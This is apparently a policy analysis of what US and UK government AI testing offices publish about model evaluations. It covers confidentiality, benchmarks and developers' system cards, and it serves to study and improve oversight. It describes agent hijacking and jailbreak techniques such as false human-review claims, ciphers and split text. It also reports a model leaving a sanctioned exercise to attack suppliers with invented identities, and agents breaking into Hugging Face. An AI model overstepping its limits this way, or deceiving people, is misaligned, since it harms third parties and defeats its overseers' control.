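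A dispute over Amazon gives some idea of how DSIT uses these exemptions. Someone asked the department about ministers' meetings with the company over an £8 billion investment. DSIT released some information and withheld the rest, citing commercial interests and the "effective conduct of public affairs", an exemption that protects the way government does its business. In December 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator that hears such complaints, ruled that the department was entitled to rely on both (ICO (2025)). The case did not concern AI testing, and the commissioner would judge another request on its own facts, but the ruling suggests that correspondence between the institute and a developer would be difficult to obtain.

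### The European Union's rules

Anyone can read the European Union's confidentiality rule, though most of the information it protects stays private. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, introduced evaluation obligations (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Those who follow the code send a safety report on each such model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive in this work.

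Under the code, developers should also publish a summary of the report, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial details. Developers have considerable room to decide that a summary is unnecessary or that a detail is sensitive. Outside testers should get "appropriate" access, which the code does not define.

The EU documents differ from the British and American results because developers write their own safety reports, even if they draw on outside tests, while CAISI and the British institute produce their own findings. A European reader may therefore learn no more about a particular model than an American reader. But European readers can find out which officials must keep information secret and on what grounds, and can ask a legislator to change the rule. American and British readers cannot do the same because they have never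 seen the agreements.

### Does confidentiality buy access?

The main argument for confidentiality is that governments would see much less without it. Both offices depend on companies' consent, and a company that expects its secrets or failures to appear in a government report may refuse. Officials would then learn about a dangerous ability at the same time as everyone else.

Some evidence suggests that developers think this way. Hurel and her co-authors, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They concluded that developers restrict outside access because of security concerns, which leaves evaluators without information they need. They list risks including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen login details, and recommend contractual as well as technical controls. Google supported the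 project. The study covered private evaluators and independent researchers rather than government regulators, so it applies to the two institutes only by analogy. The concerns are still reasonable, because someone who examines the inside of an unreleased model is handling some of the company's most valuable property.

Those concerns justify confidentiality about the model, the developer's documents and any weakness the developer has not yet fixed. They are a much weaker reason to withhold a short conclusion. Reporting that a new model did better than the previous one on cyber tasks would not help anyone steal the new model.

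A better argument for confidentiality is that it may give testers deeper access. The AI Security Institute has credited its results with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that the companies do not make public. This kind of help is hard to compel, because a company that is legally obliged to cooperate can hand over a working model, answer only the questions it must and volunteer nothing else. If confidentiality persuades engineers to explain how a filter works, testers may find weaknesses they would otherwise miss.

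Anthropic and OpenAI both kept cooperating with government testers after bad results were published. Anthropic signed its British memorandum less than three months after the institutes published their findings on its safeguards, and it later renegotiated its American agreement instead of abandoning it. OpenAI continued to work with both governments after the report on o1. These are only two companies, and they may have obtained stricter publication terms in return for continuing. Still, their record is evidence against the strong claim that developers will take part only if the results stay secret.

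A promise of confidentiality was not enough to secure access at the start. The British institute said in February 2024 that it would restrict the release of proprietary information. That spring, OpenAI and Meta were reportedly about to release new models without letting the institute test them first, while Anthropic was still discussing with it how such tests might work. By November the institute had tested 16 models. Officials said companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading" (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials have an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, but it is plausible that developers value free expert help.

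Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. In SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck said that working with CAISI signals responsibility and increases demand for security products. He was giving his own opinion rather than reporting what any developer had told him. If he is right, companies would lose something by walking away, so governments can ask for more in return than they seem to have done.

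Governments could require access by law. British officials told Hersey in 2024 that promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies, and the clause ministers proposed in October 2026 would give them powers of inspection. Under a legal duty, developers could no longer threaten to refuse access, although they might cooperate less generously. The duty would not by itself make the results public, as the European rules show, so legislators who want publication would have to require that as well.

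Governments could also keep testing voluntary but make a short public summary a condition of taking part. The summary could appear once the model is on sale and any serious weakness has been fixed or has gone unfixed for a set period. It could give the version tested, the subjects covered, whether the safeguards were on, and a sentence or two on each result. Testers could leave out anything that would help an attacker, provided they disclosed the omission.

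The weakness of this proposal is that a government may need the test more than the company does. Officials who fear that a new model can break into critical computer systems will not want to turn down a chance to examine it over a disputed summary, and the company will know that. The British government has also given up some leverage by agreeing, in the Google DeepMind memorandum, that taking part neither helps nor harms the company when it competes for public contracts, though that is a sensible rule for fair procurement.

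Even so, a government could start by asking only to confirm tests that companies have already disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both named government testers in their own published documents, so they could hardly object.

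## American reports on Chinese models and silence on American ones

For nine months after the o1 report of December 2024, the American office published no report on a specific model. Its next one, on 30 September 2025, was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had spread quickly since that January. All its reports on specific models since then have been about Chinese ones, with American models included only for comparison.

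### How many evaluations the office has published

On 5 May 2026 CAISI said it had "completed more than 40 such evaluations". NIST's pages show five published by that date. Some later accounts wrongly say that 40 were published.

| Model | Published | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 19 November 2024 | About 80 pages, together with the o1 report |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 18 December 2024 | Included in the 80 pages above |
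| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 30 September 2025 | Full report, plus a web summary of about 700 words |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 12 December 2025 | Web page of about 600 words |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 1 May 2026 | Web page of about 1,700 words |

The count could be slightly low. NIST's online list of the office's news leaves out the Kimi K2 page, so it may leave out others. The list includes an item on AI agents, published between the o1 and DeepSeek reports, that seems to be about how to test agents but may contain results for a particular model. The posts on CAISI's research blog are also about methods, such as how to catch models that cheat on tests.

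It is also unclear what CAISI counts as an evaluation. The phrase "such evaluations" directly follows a sentence about its agreements with developers, so the 40 may include only tests done under those agreements. In that case, the Chinese models are not in the total, and at most two of the 40 are public. If CAISI counts each model separately, the five reports count as seven evaluations, because they cover seven models. On any of these readings, CAISI had published fewer than one in five of its evaluations.

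### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

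The American models were well ahead of DeepSeek's in hacking and software engineering. GPT-5 solved 74% of the Cybench challenges and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, citing the full report, notes that the American and Chinese models did about equally well on science and general knowledge, and that the American models were only slightly ahead in mathematics. NIST's web summary mentions the wide gap but leaves out these closer results.

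The gaps were widest in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Hijackers got V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

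Differences of that size are unlikely to come from the scoring. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded copies, so its results don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service. The results are a good guide for a business that plans to run the model itself, but a weaker one for someone using DeepSeek's app.

Some of the headline comparisons are weaker than they look. NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The cost finding is based on a single American model, GPT-5-mini, which was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1. CAISI reasonably chose it because the two perform about equally well, but a comparison with one small model cannot show that American models in general are cheaper. On adoption, TechRepublic reported that V3.1 drew 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives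 access to many companies' models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison.

NIST also said that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic reported that V3.1 did so in 12% of its answers in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. NIST's ratio is about right for Chinese, but the ratio for English is closer to two to one.

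Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as a national victory. "American AI dominates," he said in NIST's release, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Press coverage mostly followed his framing. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) led with the warning, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* repeated the phrase "adversary AI".

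### From Kimi K2 to GLM-5.3

The later reports have plainer titles and no quotations from ministers. In December 2025 CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. CAISI's own table is more favorable to Kimi. The two models tied on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, the other cyber test, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. Kimi also scored 93.1% on one of the two mathematics tests, the highest of any model in the table, including GPT-5, but CAISI did not mention this in its findings.

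By the time of its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI had a way to combine many tests into one scale. It borrowed the method from school examinations, where statisticians use pupils' answers to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI then converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten.

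On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the frontier. This estimate is an average over five equally weighted subjects, and results varied a lot between them. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, for example.

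DeepSeek had claimed that V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found that this held on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but not on others. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI said it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. This comparison is the most useful finding in any of the reports on Chinese models, because a private test run by someone other than the developer can correct a flattering claim. American developers also choose which benchmarks to report.

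CAISI's finding on cost had also changed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them, and CAISI said so in a heading.

Three more reports on Chinese models came out after May. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, but that it never refused to help develop a working attack on software and answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared six days later. The newest report, on GLM-5.3, was on NIST's list by late November. NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks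 in controlled tests, researchers say*.

AISI's tests provide some outside support for these estimates. AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, and put the Chinese model four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber overall.

### What the reports reveal about American models

Anyone looking for the American government's results on American models has to look in the reports on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment has the most. Its appendix includes these scores, in per cent:

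| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 57.2 | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 40.7 | 70.5 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 38.1 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 21.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not given | 32 | 43.8 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known weaknesses in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges.

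CAISI tested versions of the three American models with their "system-level safeguards" disabled. These safeguards include the input and output filters used in the versions on sale. The refusals trained into the models remained. CAISI therefore had special access to the American models, presumably from the developers, and was still able to publish the scores by name. One of the models was Mythos Preview, from a line of models to which Anthropic has restricted access because it fears misuse.

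In an assessment of a Chinese model, GPT-5.5's score of 70% on difficult hacking challenges is a sign of America's lead. If the same score appeared in a report about GPT-5.5, readers would ask what happens when someone gets past the model's filters. CAISI has not published an answer.

The comparisons suggest that American safeguards have improved since 2024, when the institutes got past Sonnet's. In September 2025 the American models complied with only 5% to 12% of malicious requests. But the two rounds of tests used different requests and jailbreaks, and the later jailbreaks were already public, so developers had had a chance to block them.

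The reports contain much less detail on biology. CAISI measured how often models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. It also did not describe any specific weakness it had found in an American model, or say whether a developer had fixed one.

Unlike earlier reports, the Kimi K3 assessment does not name the strongest American models. On average, what NIST called "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while K3 completed 17. Four closed models already released to the public had completed the whole attack in earlier tests, the two best in six and seven of ten attempts. The report does not identify these models either. The network had no one defending it, so this does not show that they could do the same to a real company. NIST gave no reason for leaving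 out the names. The report was a joint one, so the two offices may have agreed on different rules.

### Why the reports are all about Chinese models

The simplest explanation for the reports on Chinese models is that the government asked for them. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, as NIST noted when it released the first DeepSeek report.

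It does not explain why there are no reports on American models. The office's list of duties on NIST's website includes assessing both "U.S. and adversary" systems and contains no instruction to keep the American results private. The office also stopped publishing reports on American models about seven months before the Action Plan. A change of president and a new mission may explain those months, but not the year that followed.

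CAISI also seems to have some freedom to choose what it publishes. It tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B for comparison with other Chinese models, but neither has a report of its own on NIST's list.

A more practical explanation is that most Chinese models are open-weight. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without needing anything from Z.ai. It therefore had no promise of confidentiality to keep and no risk that the developer would withdraw access. Both constraints apply when a company shares a model in confidence before release, and they could easily determine what CAISI publishes.

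The confidentiality argument is much weaker once an American model is on sale, because CAISI can pay for access. CAISI could also have published a report on gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, but has used it only as a comparison for DeepSeek and Kimi. NIST's list also includes no report on the open-weight models from the French company Mistral. If CAISI were choosing models for their openness, it should have reported on some of these by now. With so few reports, the absence of any one model proves little, but the pattern so far is more consistent with an instruction to study China than with the confidentiality rules.

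The Kimi K3 assessment supports the same conclusion. The two institutes published it on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot AI had released the model but not yet its weights, so they evidently do not need a downloadable model to publish.

The GLM-5.2 appendix also weakens the confidentiality explanation, because in it CAISI published named scores for American models that it had tested with special access. Its agreements therefore cannot forbid all such disclosures. The companies may have approved those scores, but their models came out ahead in that report, and nobody knows whether they would approve one in which their models did not.

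The least comfortable explanation is that the government and the American industry both like reports in which American models win. Judging by his comments, Lutnick almost certainly saw the first DeepSeek report as good publicity. It also seems to have been useful in Congress, since a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the testing office's work on Chinese models. Reports on American models would be less welcome because each would reveal one company's weaknesses to its competitors.

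The results give little sign of distortion. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, and British testers reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's cyber abilities. The V4 Pro report, which favoured the Chinese model on cost, came out in May 2026, when political control of the office was apparently tightening. Around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the office, according to a report by The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarised.

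American models were ahead overall, so even an office that tests honestly will produce comparisons that favour them if it reports only on Chinese models. Any bias would come from choosing which models to report on.

CAISI already had the American scores in its tables, so a page about GPT-5 as short as the one about Kimi K2 would have taken little more work. The office's small staff may explain why the Kimi K2 page is so short, but it is not a convincing excuse for not publishing one about GPT-5.

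Current evidence suggests that the mandate explains most of the reports on Chinese models, and confidentiality probably explains some of the silence about American models before their release. The silence after release is harder to excuse. A preference for good news is a plausible but unproven reason for it.

A dated list of the 40-odd evaluations would help most, even without the results. It would show how many covered models already on sale, since CAISI could have tested those without an agreement. It would also show whether CAISI had finished any evaluations of Chinese models and not published them. If the unpublished evaluations were the ones in which Chinese models did best, that would be strong evidence of political selection. The publication clauses in the agreements would show whether CAISI needs a developer's permission to publish. Emails about the drafts would show whether officials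 at the Commerce Department or the White House chose the subjects or changed the wording.

The office's next publications could also settle part of the question. A critical report on an American open-weight model, or prompt publication of a test in which a Chinese model came out ahead overall, would be hard to explain if the office simply preferred good news.

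## Government findings reported by the developers themselves

Most of what the public knows about CAISI's recent tests of American models comes from the companies that built them, apart from the scores in CAISI's reports on Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic describe government tests in system cards and blog posts, alongside their own results and those of private testers. For an American model released in 2026, outsiders may never learn more about CAISI's test than a few sentences in the system card.

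### The September 2025 disclosures

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about flaws that American and British government testers had found in their products. Both governments then published notices referring the public to the posts. Britain's AI Security Institute published *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which Whittaker dates to 13 September in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. NIST, the American agency, published *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) on 25 September. Neither notice describes the flaws, so all the detail comes from the companies.

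OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the most precise account. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had early access, which helped it learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released. Its staff found two new weaknesses. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting either one. They then combined the weaknesses with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

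OpenAI's description is specific enough for a security specialist to understand what went wrong. But the company did not say when CAISI found the flaws, so it is unclear how long users were exposed. Nor did it say whether CAISI tested the repair or whether anyone had checked for earlier attacks. Because the product was already in use, the case is better evidence for government testing after release than before it.

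UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse since May. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had "triaged" (assessed and prioritised) these reports and that some had led to fixes or further training of its filters, but it did not say how many were still unresolved.

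OpenAI also reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the work, an attack that got past the whole system needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while testers were developing it. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing it. This is an improvement, but it also implies that testers could still find attacks that bypassed the whole system.

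Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to detect jailbreaks. The US and UK governments tested several versions, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. In one attack, testers got material past the filter by adding a false statement that a human had already reviewed it. In others, they disguised harmful requests with ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. They also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response.

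Anthropic said that it had patched the false-review flaw, and it described improvements in response to most of the others. The exception was a universal jailbreak that the testers had recently produced with an automated system. Anthropic wrote only that it was using this jailbreak "to improve our safeguards", which suggests that it had not yet fully fixed the problem. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the jailbreak, but it gave no success rate for any of the attacks and did not say which government found which flaw.

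Five days after NIST's notice, CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek, a Chinese company, including hijacking rates for its models. The US government had left two American companies to describe their own systems' weaknesses. The success rate of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, appeared only in OpenAI's post.

### What a company can leave out

Suppose a government tester reports ten flaws and the company fixes seven. If the company writes only about those seven, readers will probably conclude that the government found seven flaws and the company fixed them all.

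Leaving details of unfixed flaws out of the post is defensible because they could help attackers. But a company that cared only about its reputation would publish the same list, so readers cannot tell from it whether the company was protecting its users or its reputation.

Companies could solve much of this problem without helping attackers by stating how many flaws the testers reported and how many were still unfixed at publication. OpenAI partly did this by giving a figure of "more than a dozen".

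Britain's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If a company discloses that the institute tested a model's safeguards but mentions no weakness, the most likely explanation is that the institute found one and the company left it out.

The weakness may not have been serious, however. The institute also found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. A statement that testers jailbroke a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also says how long it took.

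A card may also lack a government finding because there was no test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that without access before launch, the British institute misses the period when a developer can still change the safeguards. Anthropic had no British pre-release result to report for Mythos 5.1. Readers can tell this case from an omission only if the company, the government or the press reports that no test took place.

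### Government results in system cards

System cards are longer than blog posts and appear with each major model, so they ought to be a more regular source. The table includes two OpenAI cards from 2026 alongside the September 2025 posts. OpenAI reported tests by both governments in the GPT-5.5 card from late April. It published the second card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September.

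| Source | Government body | What it tested | Form of the result | Unfavourable finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2025 | CAISI | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Success rate of about 50% | Yes, fixed |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | UK AISI | Biology safeguards | Approximate number of reports | Yes, some fixed |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Jailbreak filters | Description only | Yes, at least one apparently still open |
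| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | CAISI | Biology | One sentence | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | CAISI | Cyber | Two sentences | A "marginal increase" in ability |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | UK AISI | Cyber | Scores, most with margins of error | Yes, a complete simulated attack |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 card | UK AISI | Cyber safeguards | Hours needed to break them | Yes, repair unverified |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card | UK AISI | Behaviour outside permitted limits | Counts of runs | Yes, no repair reported |

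The American government has published no separate report on any of these tests. UK AISI has published its own report on at least one of the models, Astra.

Anthropic has also reported an American government test in a system card. The biology results in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 include a section called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI". ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models dangerous enough to need stricter protections. According to the table of contents, the CAISI section and the sections before and after it all start on page 178, so Anthropic described the test in less than a page.

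### American sentences and British numbers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card reports both American and British tests of the model, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Both governments received a version close to the one OpenAI planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests.

For biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the model could help experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reported the outcome in one sentence, saying that the tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in such abilities compared with a version of GPT-5 built not to refuse requests. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI had released several other models between it and the one tested. A sharp increase on one kind of task might also not count as "broad". OpenAI gave no scores and did not say how many scenarios CAISI used.

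SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested GPT-5.5 before release, and its results in the same card are less reassuring. On tests of expert knowledge, the model scored higher than every human expert. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". The two accounts are compatible because CAISI compared the model with GPT-5, while SecureBio compared it with people and other leading models. But a reader who saw only the sentence about CAISI would be much less concerned.

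In CAISI's automated cyber tests, GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and at finding vulnerabilities, but OpenAI did not say by how much. Specialists who probed the model by hand saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model.

The British cyber results include enough numbers for a reader to analyze them. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. These figures are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15, a difference of four. UK AISI noted that GPT-5.5's overall lead in this kind of test was within the margin of error.

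UK AISI also had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had never completed it, and the best result for any model was three in ten. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended business network on its own once it was inside. Scores kept improving with more computing, up to the limit the institute had set, so the model might have done better with a higher limit.

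OpenAI reported both governments' tests in the same document, so its general attitude to openness cannot explain why the British results are much more detailed. The two offices more likely differed in what they gave the company or what they allowed it to publish. Secrecy is a plausible reason for the short biology result, given the national security scenarios. It is a weaker reason for the cyber result, because CAISI itself published scores for GPT-5.5 in its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Those scores may have come from different tests than the ones OpenAI described, but CAISI evidently did not regard every score for the model as secret.

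### When the companies report bad results

A high hacking score means that a model could do more harm, but it also shows customers that the model is good at technical work, so a company may be happy to report that a government found its model the strongest yet. Failures of safeguards or of the model's behaviour have no such commercial appeal, so they are better evidence of whether companies publish results they dislike.

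OpenAI has published at least two such findings. The GPT-5.5 card reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because OpenAI had given it a wrongly configured version. OpenAI released the model anyway and said in the card that UK AISI had not been able to confirm the fix.

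OpenAI wrote in the next paragraph of the card that the final version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks "from these campaigns". The campaigns were separate tests by outside red-teamers, so the statement does not cover UK AISI's jailbreak.

The Astra card reports a more troubling result from UK AISI, which tested whether the model would go outside a hacking exercise and attack suppliers of open-source software. The exercises were difficult, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real systems were at risk. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled this out more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. In some runs, the model invented identities to deceive developers, or made useful contributions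 to a project to win trust before submitting malicious code.

OpenAI included both worrying and reassuring details about the result. Astra considered the limits of its task in its written reasoning in every run UK AISI checked for this, but it often broke them anyway. It often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. However, it frequently suspected that the environment was fake, and it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. UK AISI was running further experiments to test this. In a separate test, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

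OpenAI had examined a similar question in its own test, with a much better result. It designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that a zero on this test did not prove good behaviour elsewhere. The British result shows that the warning was justified, and without it readers would have had no example of the problem.

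The overview at the top of the card is more favourable than the British section. In the overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". It also admitted that Astra's behaviour had become harder to monitor, but in none of the overview's seven points did it mention the British government's finding that the model had gone out of bounds.

The British section also gives no figure for Sol on the supply-chain test, although OpenAI compared the two models throughout its own alignment tests. UK AISI gave the comparison in its own report of 28 September. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs with OpenAI's cyber filters off, against 6.3% for Sol. Readers of the card's British section could not have learned that the newer model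 did worse on this test, though OpenAI may not have had the comparison when it wrote the card. The 29.2% also differs from the card's 12%, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some way.

OpenAI also gave half a sentence to a British finding about how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. It referred to UK AISI evaluations "suggesting" that the length of task Astra can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. If that is right, it matters a great deal for monitoring, because OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, to notice misbehaviour. OpenAI gave no scores or description of the test alongside the finding.

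### How far readers can rely on the cards

Developers are unlikely to invent a government finding, because the agency would notice and a company that depends on its goodwill would gain little. The British section of the Astra card includes UK AISI's doubts about its own method and its plans for further work, which suggests that the institute supplied or approved much of the text. The agency's scrutiny is a decent safeguard against false statements but a poor one against omissions, because an agency that has agreed to keep results private may have no way to object when a company leaves one out.

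Developers can also change a card after publishing it. OpenAI revised the Astra card three times in September 2026, rewriting parts of the section on the model's behaviour, removing a chart it thought confusing, and correcting some health scores. It listed these changes at the top of the card, and none of them concerns the British findings. The chapter on safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report, which OpenAI keeps private because some of the details could help attackers.

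Outside researchers have begun to study the cards. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a research organisation, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they were. Such a review cannot uncover a government finding that the company never mentioned, though it can identify a missing method or an unsupported claim.

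The prospect of a separate government report may do more to keep companies candid. OpenAI knew that UK AISI might publish its own account of Astra, and a large gap between that account and the card would have been embarrassing. CAISI no longer reports on American models, so OpenAI faces much less risk of being contradicted over CAISI's results. This could partly explain why the British findings in OpenAI's cards are more detailed and less flattering than the American ones, although stricter American secrecy would produce the same pattern. A card written after CAISI had published its results would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

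## What the British institute publishes and withholds

Since 2024, UK AISI has published far more about American models than CAISI has, including results that embarrassed companies that had given it access. But it has reported on only a minority of the models it has tested, and it has apparently never published what any specific frontier model can do in biology or chemistry.

### The first promises

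In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document, the UK government promised that the new body would "make its work available to the world". Ian Hogarth (2024), the institute's chair, announced in *Third progress report* on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. Four days later, the institute said it would publish only "a select portion" of its results.

In the same policy statement, the AI Safety Institute declined to call any model safe, for much the same reasons it later gave in the joint reports. It was not a regulator and took no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

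The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to this approach that May in *Safety first?*, arguing that the British tests were failing to give "appropriate assurance" that AI systems were safe. It called for legal powers and for tests tied to particular uses. AISI could fairly reply that it had never offered assurance, but that doesn't help members of the public who want it and may reasonably assume that a government safety institute provides it.

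The February statement also contained an early example of how the institute would handle biology. The institute had put 101 microbiology questions to models released between 2021 and 2023. The statement reported that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%, but it did not name the models.

### Models under colour names

On 20 May 2024 AISI published its first full set of results, for five publicly available models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know which products these were, or whether AISI had tested the latest versions. Each developer privately received detailed findings on its own model.

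Most of the models answered more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions about as well as human experts did. The best solved more than half of the hacking challenges for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. When AISI used simple jailbreaks, every model it attacked complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts.

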